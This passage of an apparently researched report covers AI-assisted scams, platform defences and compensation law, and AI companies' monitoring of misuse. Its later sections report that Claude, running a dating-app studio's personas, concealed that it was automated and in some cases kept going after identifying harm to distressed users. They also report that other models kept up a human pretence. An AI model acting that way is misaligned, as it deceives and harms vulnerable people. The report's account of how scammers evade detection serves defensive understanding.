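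Banks face a similar problem when a worried customer calls. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) notes that such conversations begin with greetings and identity checks, which contain no information about the scam. Its detector, EARS, learns from written scam reports and gives no verdict until the customer mentions a detail that points to a particular scheme.

### Scam warnings on phones

To warn people in time, software has to read their private messages as they arrive. These may contain details about health, money or family that the user would not knowingly share with a technology company. Adnan and colleagues used open-weight models partly so that the operator of a detector could keep conversations on its own computers. But their main model has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a phone, so users would still have to send their conversations to a server. *One Size Fits All?* (2025)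 proposes a compromise for phone calls, in which software removes private details according to the user's preferences.

Phone companies have mostly chosen smaller models that run on the device. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, the company's Scam Detection feature warns users during a call if the caller uses speech patterns associated with fraud. It is off by default, never runs on calls with contacts, and does not store the conversation or send it elsewhere. A version for text messages is available in more than 20 countries. On some of the newest phones in the US, Canada and the UK, this version uses Google's Gemini model, which the company says is better at recognising romance-baiting scams.

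Google hasn't given error rates to support that claim. Its figure of 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month covers everything Android blocks or warns about, including ordinary spam, so it can't show how often the warnings are right. Google's help page *Use Scam Detection* says the call feature isn't 100% accurate and can't detect every scam. The privacy protection may be weaker for texts. The Stack reports that Google says it "may also ephemerally process" the contents of unencrypted messages.

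WhatsApp began introducing a similar feature, Scam Alert, in December 2026. It is optional and checks only messages from people outside the user's contacts. A warning pauses the chat and shows where the sender is messaging from and whether the two people share any groups (Pogorelec, 2026, *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts*). The user can then block the sender, report them or mark the chat as trusted. The sender doesn't see the warning.

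WhatsApp's owner, Meta, trained the model on conversations that users had reported as scams (Meta, 2026). Users' messages stay on their phones unless they choose to share them. A secure system combines counts from many phones and adds random noise, so WhatsApp receives only approximate totals of how many warnings appeared and what people did next. Meta also publishes the model so that researchers can test it, although scammers could presumably test it too.

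This design protects privacy, but it makes the detector's accuracy hard to measure. Meta estimates the false positive rate from what users do after a warning. A romance-baiting victim who trusts the scammer may mark the chat as trusted, which would make a correct warning look like a false positive. The totals also leave out scams that never triggered a warning. Meta's technical description gives no error rates, and Pogorelec notes that legitimate messages can set off the alert.

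Marking a chat as trusted also turns off further warnings in it, so a scammer has to persuade the victim to dismiss only one alert, perhaps weeks before mentioning money. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) instead proposes a model on the phone that follows the whole conversation and adapts its warnings as the scam develops. In a user study, the system raised participants' suspicion during simulated scams and kept it high, though suspicious people may still pay.

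WhatsApp is starting Scam Alert in countries where English is widely spoken and plans to add more languages in 2027. The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed were already using ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian.

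## What social platforms do against bots and scams

A warning on a victim's phone does not stop the scammer from using the same account to contact other people. Only the platform can close that account. Platforms can also make it harder to open new accounts, stop paying for farmed views and reject dishonest advertisers. Governments are starting to decide who should repay victims when these measures fail.

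### X's purges of reply bots

In October 2025, Nikita Bier of X announced that the company had removed 1.7 million reply bots in a week. X didn't disclose how it had identified them, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s X cracks down on 1.7 million spam bots* (2025). In April 2026, Bier said X was suspending 208 accounts a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). At that rate, X would suspend about 300,000 accounts a day and match the October total in under six days, but Bier was describing a wave of bans rather than an ordinary week. In July 2026, X removed another 42,000 accounts using chatbots to reply automatically.

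Spammers adapt quickly. In Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, Bier describes one who changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. Some spammers began generating replies with Grok, X's own chatbot, until X blocked that too. Bier said the company now needed 12 to 18 hours to respond to a new method. At that speed, the spammer's 40 methods would have worked for a total of 20 to 30 days out of about 180. X was probably slower at first, so the real figure may be higher.

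It is hard to judge from X's totals how well it finds bots, because they don't show what share of the removed accounts were automated (precision) or what share of all bots were removed (recall). Suppose X checked 400 million genuine accounts and wrongly flagged one in 1,000. It would remove 400,000 people, nearly a quarter of a 1.7 million total, and readers couldn't tell from the announcement. A rising total could mean that X is finding a larger share of the bots or that operators are creating more of them.

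The bait experiment by Akhtar and colleagues provides a rare outside estimate of the share of malicious accounts that X catches. After about nine months, X had suspended more than half of the malicious accounts in the experiment. This was before the recent purges, and nobody outside X has published a similar test since they began.

### Scam-centre accounts at Meta

Meta's totals are larger still. Its *Scam Protection Center* reports that Facebook removed 1.1 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025 and detected 99.9% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only the accounts Facebook removed, so it would be the same if Facebook had missed another billion. It would rise if users gave up on reporting because it was too much trouble.

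Meta also linked 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts to scam centres in 2025, according to its *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026). It took down 6.8 million such accounts on WhatsApp in the first half of that year, according to an Associated Press story carried by B360. In October 2026 Meta announced that it had removed more than 3.7 million accounts, pages and groups in an operation that the UK's National Crime Agency coordinated against West African scam networks (NigerianEye's *Meta removes 3.7m accounts in crackdown on West African scam networks* (2026)). Fourteen other technology companies took part, and Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) calls it the largest operation of its kind.

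In December, Meta (2026) reported removing over 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, in which a scammer threatens to publish a victim's intimate pictures. Adding these figures together would be a mistake because some count pages and groups as well as accounts, and the same network could appear in more than one.

Another of Meta's operations shows how scammers get around checks on new accounts. *3.6m ‘shell pages’ on Facebook, Instagram found primed for scams* (Sun, 2026) describes pages that criminal syndicates create and leave empty until they are old enough not to look suspicious. The syndicates then activate the pages and have them interact with one another before starting a scam. An empty page has no text for a detector to analyse, so the best evidence is likely to be how and when it was created.

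Singapore's police warned Meta about the tactic, and in July 2026 the company acted against 3.64 million such pages before scammers had used them. The figure counts the pages the syndicates had in reserve and doesn't measure how many victims they would have found.

Police information also helped in other cases. For each suspicious account or page that the Singapore police flagged, Meta found four more to act against. This led to action against more than 113,000 accounts and pages in the first half of 2026. In an operation with Thai police and the FBI, Meta disabled over 150,000 accounts and contributed to 21 arrests. Arrests can stop people from opening new accounts, although those arrested at scam centres may be trafficking victims rather than organisers.

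Scammers can also move a conversation from a dating app to a messaging service before the first platform acts. Companies try to address this by sharing information. In March 2026 Meta signed a voluntary industry accord against scams with companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Match Group, which runs dating apps. X didn't sign it.

### Genuine users who lose their accounts

In March 2026, a faulty new spam filter on X flagged genuine accounts for about 12 hours. Bier said that X had reinstated 99% of them (PiunikaWeb, 2026) but did not say how many it had flagged. If the filter had flagged 100,000 accounts, 1,000 would still have been locked out.

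The fault can't explain all the complaints that PiunikaWeb found. One user said that X had suspended an account with 249,000 followers more than four months earlier. Others said they had done little more than like posts, repost and scroll. Some said that X rejected their appeals within seconds and never told them what they had supposedly done wrong, which made the suspensions hard to contest. These claims come from the users themselves, so some of the suspensions may have been justified.

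Appeals sometimes work. During the July purge, a user who had received a spam notice asked for a review and got the account back about 12 hours later.

X has been enforcing a broad rule against automation. In February Bier warned that X might suspend an account, and any associated accounts, unless a human was "tapping on the screen". Read literally, the rule could catch people who schedule posts or use accessibility software. Developers were to wait before connecting bots unless they used X's official API, and later that month X restricted automated replies through the API as well.

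A wrongful suspension often harms a genuine user more than a correct one harms a scammer. The scammer can buy another X account for around $17, but someone who has spent years gaining 249,000 followers can't easily replace them.

### Making accounts more expensive

Removing accounts works better when new ones are expensive. An account pays for itself if:

earnings per day × days before suspension > cost of the account

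A platform can therefore discourage operators by shortening an account's life or by raising its price.

The most common way to make fake accounts more expensive is to check a phone number. The platform sends a code to the number and allows only a few accounts for each one. This stops someone from opening 1,000 accounts with a single phone, but operators can rent numbers or run large collections of cheap handsets. Identity checks, which ask for an official document or a selfie, are harder to defeat, but Gressel and colleagues found that scam operations already pay $70 to $100 for the documents behind a single profile.

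At a price of $70, identity checks would hurt engagement farmers much more than scammers. A farmer earning $8.50 per million verified views would need more than 8 million views to recover that amount, while a scammer could recover it from one victim's first small deposit.

Identity checks would also harm some honest users. A dissident or somebody hiding from a violent partner may not want a company to hold a document that connects their name to their posts. People who share a phone or have no passport might fail the check. Paid subscriptions raise similar problems for poorer users. An engagement farmer can treat $38 a year as a business expense, but an ordinary user has no income from the account to cover it.

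Limits on posting make it more expensive to send replies in bulk. If a platform allowed 50 replies a day per account, an operator who wanted to send 10,000 a day would need 200 accounts, which would cost $3,400 at $17 each. The limit has to be fairly low to matter. Many of the fake support bots on X waited at least five minutes between replies, which allows at most 288 a day. A limit low enough to constrain them would also affect football fans during a match and small businesses answering their customers.

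#### Country labels and regional replies

X has also tried to make foreign reply farming less profitable. It shows where accounts are based and lets users restrict replies to a particular country or region. Tech-ish links both features to the cross-border reply spam that Bier described.

On X, an American who limits replies to the United States can keep out a reply farm in Lagos without identifying any of its accounts, but this also keeps out every honest user in Nigeria. A country label on each account is less severe because it leaves the decision to readers, but it may endanger people who criticise the government they live under. Users can get around the labels with a VPN, and X hasn't published the labels' error rates or how much spam the reply restrictions have prevented.

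Facebook is testing warnings about friend requests from accounts that show suspicious signs, such as having few mutual friends or listing a different country. This use of location is milder than blocking requests, because an emigrant can still contact an old classmate, who may have to dismiss a warning first.

#### Proof of personhood

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to limit each person to one account per platform without revealing who they are. An issuer checks that somebody is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, for example by scanning their eyes or an identity document, and gives them a secret digital key. The key generates a different code for each platform. If someone tries to open a second account on a platform, the code repeats and the platform can refuse the account. Two platforms can't compare codes to find users they share.

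Such a scheme would seriously hinder someone running 1,000 bots alone. It would do much less against a scam compound with 260 people contacting victims, since each of them could pass the check. Operators could also rent other people's credentials, and the people who most need money would be the most likely to rent theirs out. If the platform then banned a credential, the operator would lose a small fee, but the credential's owner might be unable to open an account again.

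Paying people to enrol raises a related concern about consent. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, offered cryptocurrency in return for iris scans, and many Kenyans queued to take part. Kenya's government suspended the sign-ups in 2023 over privacy and security concerns.

A platform could make the credential optional to reduce the harm to people who can't or won't enrol. Accounts without one could keep posting under stricter limits, which would preserve anonymity for people who post occasionally and still make bulk posting harder.

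### Payout rules

Changing the payout rules targets engagement farmers' income rather than their accounts, so a genuine user who loses payments by mistake can at least keep posting.

Reply spam continued after X stopped paying for replies in January 2026. It's unclear whether the change reduced reply farming, because there are no comparable figures from before it. Some farmers had another source of income by July. Bier said that most of the 42,000 accounts removed that month had been posting about AI to gain followers and attract paid promotion offers from AI companies. X has much less control over those payments than over its own.

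X also prepared to weight views from a creator's own country more heavily than views from abroad. Musk paused the plan after creators with international audiences protested, according to Tech-ish. For example, if foreign views counted a tenth as much as local ones (an invented figure), a Nigerian account with 90% of its views abroad would lose 81% of its payout. A Lagos musician with fans in London would lose the same share as a reply farmer with the same audience.

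Meta and YouTube have focused on what people post. In July 2025 Facebook said that accounts which repeatedly reused other people's photos, videos or text would temporarily lose reach and access to its payout programmes. That month YouTube also renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and clarified that this included mass-produced videos. X also emphasises originality in its Original Content Rewards programme.

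Newly generated posts get around a ban on copying. A ban on mass-produced content covers them in principle, but applying it takes more judgement. A teacher who makes 200 maths videos with the same slides is using a template, and so is an engagement farmer who has a model produce 200 videos about imaginary celebrities, so the platform has to decide whether each video offers viewers anything new.

Little public evidence shows whether these rules work. The companies have announced penalties without showing how the amount of farmed content changed afterwards. The spam figures that Bier published in March 2026 are the closest to such evidence, but they cover only one point in time.

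### Scam advertising

Scammers can use reply bots to find victims one post at a time, or pay a platform to advertise an offer to thousands of likely victims at once.

In November 2025, Reuters published Meta's internal estimates of its revenue from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Late in 2024, Meta had projected that these advertisements would bring in about 10% of its annual revenue, or $16 billion, according to the reporting reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day. This figure counts every showing, so one advertisement shown to a million people counts a million times.

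#### The 95% threshold

PPC Land reports that Meta banned advertisers only when it was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud. Below that level, it charged suspected fraudsters higher prices.

Any such threshold involves a choice between two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is fraudulent, L the cost of letting a fraudster continue and W the cost of banning an honest business. A ban is worthwhile when:

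p × L > (1 − p) × W

Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers made sense only if banning one honest advertiser was as bad as letting 19 fraudsters continue, since a 95% probability of fraud means 19 fraudsters for every honest advertiser. If Meta's estimates were accurate, nine out of ten advertisers with a 90% score were fraudsters, and Meta kept accepting their money.

Charging scammers more for advertising can still reduce the number of scam advertisements people see, because Meta sells advertising space by auction and scammers facing higher prices will win fewer auctions. But the scammers who take the most money from each victim can best afford the surcharge, and Meta earns more each time they pay it.

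The Australian broadcaster 2LT, citing Reuters, reports that a 2025 document set "revenue guardrails" that limited how much income Meta would give up by blocking advertisements that broke its rules.

The fines Meta expected were small compared with its income from scam advertisements. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* describes one document in which Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion. Another put its income from just the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, enough to cover a $1 billion fine in about seven weeks.

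#### Meta's reply and what followed

Meta called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but declined to provide an updated one, according to Which?, a British consumer group. Meta said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than 50% in 15 months, and that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams or because people had stopped reporting them.

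By March 2026, US lawmakers were calling for an investigation into whether Meta facilitated and profited from fraudulent advertising (The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*). That month, Meta announced that it would verify more advertisers, with the goal of raising verified businesses' share of its advertising revenue from 70% to 90% by the end of 2026. It said the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops.

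Verification makes it harder for a banned advertiser to return under a new name, but it doesn't prove that the advertiser is honest. A scammer who can buy identity documents for a profile might also buy them for an advertising account. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue, the unverified 10% of revenue would be nearly as much as the $16 billion the company expected from scams and banned goods, although Meta says it will require verification for all of the riskiest types of advertiser.

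Meta removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, or about 13 million a month. At a September 2026 briefing in Singapore, it reported removing 65 million so far that year, or 7 to 11 million a month, depending on whether the count ended in September or June. Scammers may have placed fewer advertisements because of verification, or Meta may have caught a smaller share of them. The proportion of removed advertisements that Meta found before users reported them rose from 92% to 94%, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because both figures leave out advertisements that nobody caught.

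On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of scam advertisements had been seen billions of times in the EU. The Commission found that Meta hadn't properly assessed tactics such as AI-generated videos of public figures recommending investments. It also found that Meta hadn't taken adequate measures to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in large numbers, often automatically, or given users adequate tools for reporting them.

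The European Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, train its reviewers better and exchange warnings with banks. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding that it failed to stop scam ads and can still contest it, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's own 10% estimate implies a 2024 turnover of about $160 billion, so the maximum fine would be nearly $10 billion, more than a year's income from the advertisements it considered legally riskiest. A fine of that size could change Meta's calculation, while $1 billion probably wouldn't. But the Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024, and a possible fine several years away deters less than an immediate one.

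### Who repays the victim

Fines go to governments, so they don't directly help people who have lost money. The UK, the EU and Australia have each chosen a different way to compensate victims.

| | UK | EU | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2024 | Probably late 2028 | 31 March 2027 for most duties |
| Who pays the victim | The sending and receiving payment firms | The victim's bank | A bank, telecoms company or platform that failed in its duties |
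| Main coverage | Domestic transfers by consumers | Scammers posing as the victim's own bank | Scams involving the regulated businesses |
| Main limits | £100 excess and £85,000 maximum | No refund after gross negligence | Usually depends on showing a failure |
| Platform's share | Nothing | Repays the bank if it lost its legal protection over the content | Compensation, and penalties of up to A$50 million per breach |

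#### The UK makes payment firms pay

The British scheme covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a scammer tricks somebody into making a bank transfer. Refunds used to depend on a voluntary code but have been mandatory since October 2024. The firms that send and receive the money share the cost (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Refunds have a £100 excess and an £85,000 maximum (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

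An independent evaluation found that the UK's policies had reduced fraud losses by £73 million a year and the number of cases by about 35,000. The share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65% overall, and to 97% for claims within the scheme, according to A&O Shearman, a law firm. The overall share is lower because the rules don't cover some scams, including those that use international payments.

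The scheme reimburses more losses than it prevents. Plenitude Consulting, citing the regulator's figures, says that victims received £249.6 million in the latest 12 months, more than three times the estimated £73 million annual reduction in fraud. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, which summarises the evaluation, warns that some fraud may have shifted to payment methods the scheme doesn't cover. The estimated reduction is also small compared with the £1.3 billion in financial fraud losses reported for 2025.

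So far, there is little evidence that guaranteed refunds make people careless, which is one objection to them. In the first quarter of 2026, firms rejected about 1,700 claims, or 2%, because the customer hadn't been careful enough, slightly below the average for the previous four quarters. The evaluation also found no significant problem with customer carelessness.

The firms with the most fraud at the start improved the most. Having to pay refunds may have led them to invest in prevention, but a firm with an unusually bad year would probably have improved anyway.

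#### The EU makes platforms pay in narrow cases

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation requires banks to refund customers when a scammer poses as their bank through a channel attributed to the bank, such as its phone number. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the customer must notify the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund the money or explain its refusal, and it must prove any claim that the customer was grossly negligent.

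René Repasi, one of the European Parliament's main negotiators, called the agreement a "win for Parliament" because platforms will sometimes have to reimburse banks (Agence Europe's *Payment services*). A bank that traces a customer's loss to a fraudulent post can report the post to the platform. If the platform doesn't remove the post quickly, it can lose the protection that the Digital Services Act normally gives to companies that host other people's content. It then has to compensate banks for refunding customers defrauded through that post.

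A platform can lose the same protection even when nobody has reported the fraud, if it knew facts that should have led a diligent company to recognise it. But the regulation doesn't require platforms to search for scams, which limits how often banks will be able to recover their money.

Most social scams in which a persona wins the victim's trust fall outside this rule. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't cover payments to somebody posing as a relative on WhatsApp or as an investment adviser. A romance-baiting victim might get a refund if their bank can't show that both banks involved monitored the payment for fraud, but the clause that makes platforms compensate banks doesn't mention such refunds.

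The regulation may do more to stop investment scams before anyone loses money. The largest platforms will have to ask advertisers of financial services for evidence that they are authorised, and refuse those who don't provide it. They will also have to make their best efforts to check the information with automated tools, since a scammer could copy a real company's registration number. Scammers who advertise a job or a relationship and mention investment only later would avoid this check.

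*Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the EU's governments approved the regulation's text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote was due on 14 December. The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so banks and platforms are unlikely to have to follow it before autumn 2028.

#### Australia spreads responsibility

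Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams (ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*). Parliament passed it in February 2025. In 2024 Australians reported 494,732 scams with losses of at least A$2.03 billion, according to ANAO, the national audit office.

Victims can sue a company that fails in its duties, and regulators can seek penalties of up to A$50 million for each breach, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). The government's draft rules of May 2026 proposed automatic refunds for verified losses below A$3,000, without a full investigation. Somebody who lost their savings to a romance-baiting scam would still have to pursue a full claim.

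The Australian Financial Complaints Authority will handle scam disputes involving platforms, phone companies and banks (Libatique (2026), in *AFCA gets the job as Australia’s scams dispute authority*). This should spare victims from complaining separately to companies that could blame one another.

Critics think victims will still find it hard to get their money back. NICE Actimize's *The 2026 Status of the Australian Scam Prevention Framework* (2026), which cites a submission by consumer groups, objects that companies certify their own compliance and that "reasonable steps" is too vague to enforce consistently. NICE Actimize sells fraud-prevention software, so it benefits if companies worry about the law. But the concern about vagueness is reasonable, because a victim can't see how a platform's detectors work and would struggle to show that better ones would have prevented the loss.

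### Should platforms pay?

One argument for making platforms pay for scam losses is that they can see signs of a scam before banks do. A bank may learn of a romance-baiting scam only when the customer transfers money, whereas a social platform may have hosted the fake profile for weeks. British banks have argued that they shouldn't bear the full cost of a problem that also involves technology and telecoms companies (The Paypers). A UK regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than double the share of all other social platforms combined, according to Reuters. Britain's scheme for refunding scam victims doesn't require Meta to contribute.

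Making a platform pay compensation would also change which suspicious advertisers it bans. In the threshold formula, a ban at 95% certainty implies that W is 19 times L. If compensation made each missed fraudster five times as expensive, the threshold would fall to 19 ÷ (19 + 5), or 79%, and the platform would ban many fraudsters who could previously have stayed.

It would also ban more honest businesses, which is one of the main arguments against liability. If platforms had to pay for scams in private messages, they would also have a reason to suspend ordinary users who looked slightly suspicious, and X's faulty filter shows how many ordinary activities can look that way. Platforms might also want to read more private conversations or stop offering encrypted ones.

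Liability could also be unfair when a scam uses several services. A scammer might meet the victim on a dating app, talk to them on WhatsApp, send them to a fake trading site and collect the money through a cryptocurrency exchange. Dividing the loss equally would ignore differences in what each company knew, but investigating every case would be slow. The EU's approach avoids some of these problems by making platforms pay only when they had reason to know about the content. This gives them a strong incentive to act on warnings but a much weaker one to look for scams themselves.

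If a platform covered a scam victim's whole refund, banks would have less reason to stop suspicious payments. If it paid very little, it might accept the cost as it would a small fine. Dividing the cost fairly requires better information about where scams start. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to reach their victims.

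## What AI companies' own monitoring has caught and what it misses

A social platform sees a scammer's message only once it is sent, but the AI company whose model wrote it may also have the instructions behind it, the victim's earlier replies and the scammers' office paperwork. This is why provider-side monitoring, an AI company's search of its own users' activity for misuse, has produced some unusually detailed accounts of how scammers work. However, each AI company can search only its own service, and scammers can use many others.

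### How the monitoring works

AI companies can compare a new account's internet address and other details with those of known offenders before the user types anything. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a North Korean hacking group that opened four accounts in October 2024, using internet addresses and domains that other researchers had already exposed. Automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the others without sending a prompt.

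Once an account is active, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check its conversations for prohibited activity. They can block an answer or flag the account for review. Anthropic also has a tool called Clio, which analyses conversations automatically in a way meant to protect users' privacy. Clio led the company to a Russian-speaking malware developer.

Human investigators then try to work out what a suspicious account is doing and who else is involved. They link accounts that share an internet connection or a way of working, and search the web for text the model wrote. In June 2025 OpenAI described a task scam it named "Wrong Number", whose operators wrote to people in languages including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. Investigators used AI translation to read the conversations.

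Seeing scammers' drafts can help an AI company spot tricks that victims would struggle to notice. One operation, probably in Cambodia, invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen investors seemed to be discussing an expert's advice. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), the scammers had translated the whole discussion from Chinese in a single block, so OpenAI could see that all the messages had the same author.

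Investigations can also start with tips from other companies and independent researchers, or occasionally with messages from the scammers themselves. The "Wrong Number" scam operation, for example, sent one of its job offers to an OpenAI investigator's phone.

After an investigation the company bans the accounts, adjusts its classifiers and often shares its findings with other companies and the authorities. Google lists similar defences for its Gemini models, and Google (2026) reports disabling accounts linked to misuse, including phishing. In January 2025 Microsoft sued ten members of a foreign group that it accused of bypassing the protections on its Azure OpenAI services, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025).

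### Dating apps run mostly by a model

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case, GTG-15001, in which an app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 messages per person, or six or seven a day. If a human worker could send 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 workers to send as many.

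The studio advertised the service as fully human, but roughly three in four of the profiles its American users swiped through were AI personas. The rest belonged to gig workers, whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid for each message, video call and social media follow. These workers did what Claude couldn't, such as appearing live on video, which reassured users who had begun to wonder whether anyone on the app was real.

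The gig workers wrote little themselves, because a smaller model from another company suggested three replies for each conversation and the worker tapped one. When no worker was free, the apps could show a prerecorded "video" instead. The apps also invented likes and profile visits, and tracked which users had started to suspect a bot.

Each message used up part of a user's allowance, and users could buy more with in-app coins. A romance-baiting scammer earns nothing until the victim invests, but this studio made money from the conversation itself. It therefore didn't need senior staff to take over when it was time to get money from the victim, which probably made the business much easier to automate. Anthropic gives no figures for the studio's income, so it's unclear how many of the 25,000 people paid or how much they lost.

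#### Why Claude didn't refuse

Claude stayed in persona in practically every exchange Anthropic sampled. The studio's system prompt resembled one for an ordinary companion or role-play app, where users know they are chatting with an invented character. The studio deceived users through what it told them and how it charged them, and neither was visible in the conversation. The same flirtatious message would be harmless in an app that told people they were talking to AI.

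The prompt contained some clues in its instructions that the personas never reveal they were automated and that they deflect requests for photos or video calls. But honest role-play apps also ask a model to stay in character, so a rule against such instructions would affect them too. Claude isn't unusual in following these instructions. When Gressel and colleagues told models from three companies to pose as human, they all kept up the pretence.

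Missing context can't explain every exchange. In a small number of the sampled cases, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, the text it produces before it answers, but continued in persona anyway. Some of these users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. More information about the studio might not have helped in these cases, because Claude had already identified the problem without it.

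Anthropic doesn't explain how it discovered the operation. Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, which resell access to AI models and disguise where the requests come from. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through its general checks for account abuse. How the studio got its accounts may therefore have been a better clue than what its personas wrote.

Anthropic banned the accounts, including some that the studio's employees held directly. It also told the other AI companies how the studio had used their models, and told Apple and Google how the apps had avoided their reviews.

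### Scam offices in Cambodia

The scam networks that OpenAI has described relied more on people. One of them, which OpenAI named "Date Bait" in February 2026, targeted Indonesian men with a flirtatious chatbot. It bought social media ads for a dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis" and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The chatbot asked the men to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent them to Telegram.

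On Telegram, the partly automated receptionist persuaded the men to join a fake dating platform. A feed showed AI-generated announcements congratulating imaginary clients on their prizes. A human "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing each victim to complete increasingly expensive "missions", such as paying a hotel deposit.

The scammers then invented fees to collect one last large payment. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a supposed data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at around 16,500 rupiah to the dollar it would be about $1,200.

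OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify these figures because its main source was what the scammers had typed into its products.

Such records can overstate how much scammers took. The network's daily reports gave every target a "kill" value, an estimate of how much to demand at the end, but victims may have paid far less. In compounds where managers beat workers for missing quotas, the workers also have good reason to exaggerate their progress. But the records could also understate the takings, because they leave out any conversations the scammers had without ChatGPT.

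Some users hardly tried to hide what they were doing. One asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

#### The Poipet network

OpenAI began investigating the network around Poipet after a lead from WhatsApp, which had the accounts that contacted victims. OpenAI had the drafts and the office records.

The network ran several kinds of scam at once. Some workers used dating personas to steer people into cryptocurrency or gold investments, while others offered fake gambling bonuses or posed as police officers and demanded fines for invented crimes. The scammers also used ChatGPT to make images of forged passports and legal notices. In its July 2026 account, OpenAI estimates from the scammers' conversations that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some conversations mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify those losses.

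A platform or bank that looks for one type of scam could miss part of an operation like this. OpenAI found records showing that the same organisation ran all of the scams.

#### The fake law firms

OpenAI gave the name "False Witness" to the group behind the fake law firms that offered to recover stolen money. Its members also impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's complaint centre. They used ChatGPT to make false bar association cards and to write confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere.

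A request for a fake membership card is suspicious in itself, unlike the translations the group asked for most often. Its messages suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, with the same caveat as before. However, the FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had publicly warned about the scam, which provides some outside confirmation of it.

### Tools for other people's accounts

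In August 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram bot that gave romance scammers access to several models and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model", meaning it was good at emotional replies. Users could ask the bot for compliments to send a potential victim, for example. It had over 10,000 monthly users, but some may not have used Claude, and the figure doesn't show how many people they contacted.

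Another operator ran more than 100 social media accounts for political clients, using Claude to write for the accounts and to decide whether each should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts reached tens of thousands of real users. Their messages resembled state propaganda, though Anthropic couldn't confirm that a government was involved.

A comment-spam network in the Philippines worked more like a reply farm. A marketing company used ChatGPT to suggest themes for replies to political posts, then to write comments in bulk, each up to about ten words long. Accounts on TikTok and Facebook posted thousands of these comments, mostly in support of President Marcos. OpenAI called the operation "High Five" because of its cheerful tone and its five TikTok channels.

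The comments OpenAI found each had fewer than ten likes, shares or replies, and most had none. The network generated several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments under one news report. Its accounts had few followers or friends, which fits OpenAI's later finding that an account's popularity matters more than who wrote the text.

| Case | Published | What the model did | Reported scale | How the company found it |
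|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps (GTG-15001) | September 2026 | Played most of the people on the apps | 4,700 personas and 25,000 people in two weeks | Not stated |
| Poipet network | July 2026 | Wrote and translated messages, forged documents | Hundreds of targets* | Tip from WhatsApp |
| "Date Bait" | February 2026 | Ran a chatbot, wrote and translated messages | Hundreds of targets at a time* | Not stated |
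| "False Witness" | February 2026 | Translated messages, made false credentials | At least six fake law firms | Not stated |
| Telegram bot | August 2025 | Wrote messages for romance scammers | Over 10,000 monthly users | Tip from an independent researcher |
| "Wrong Number" | June 2025 | Translated messages, wrote job offers | Unknown | Not stated, though one text reached an investigator |
| "High Five" | June 2025 | Wrote political comments | Thousands of comments | Not stated |
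| Political accounts for hire | Spring 2025 | Wrote posts and chose how accounts reacted | Over 100 accounts | Not stated |

*\*Based on the scammers' own messages.*

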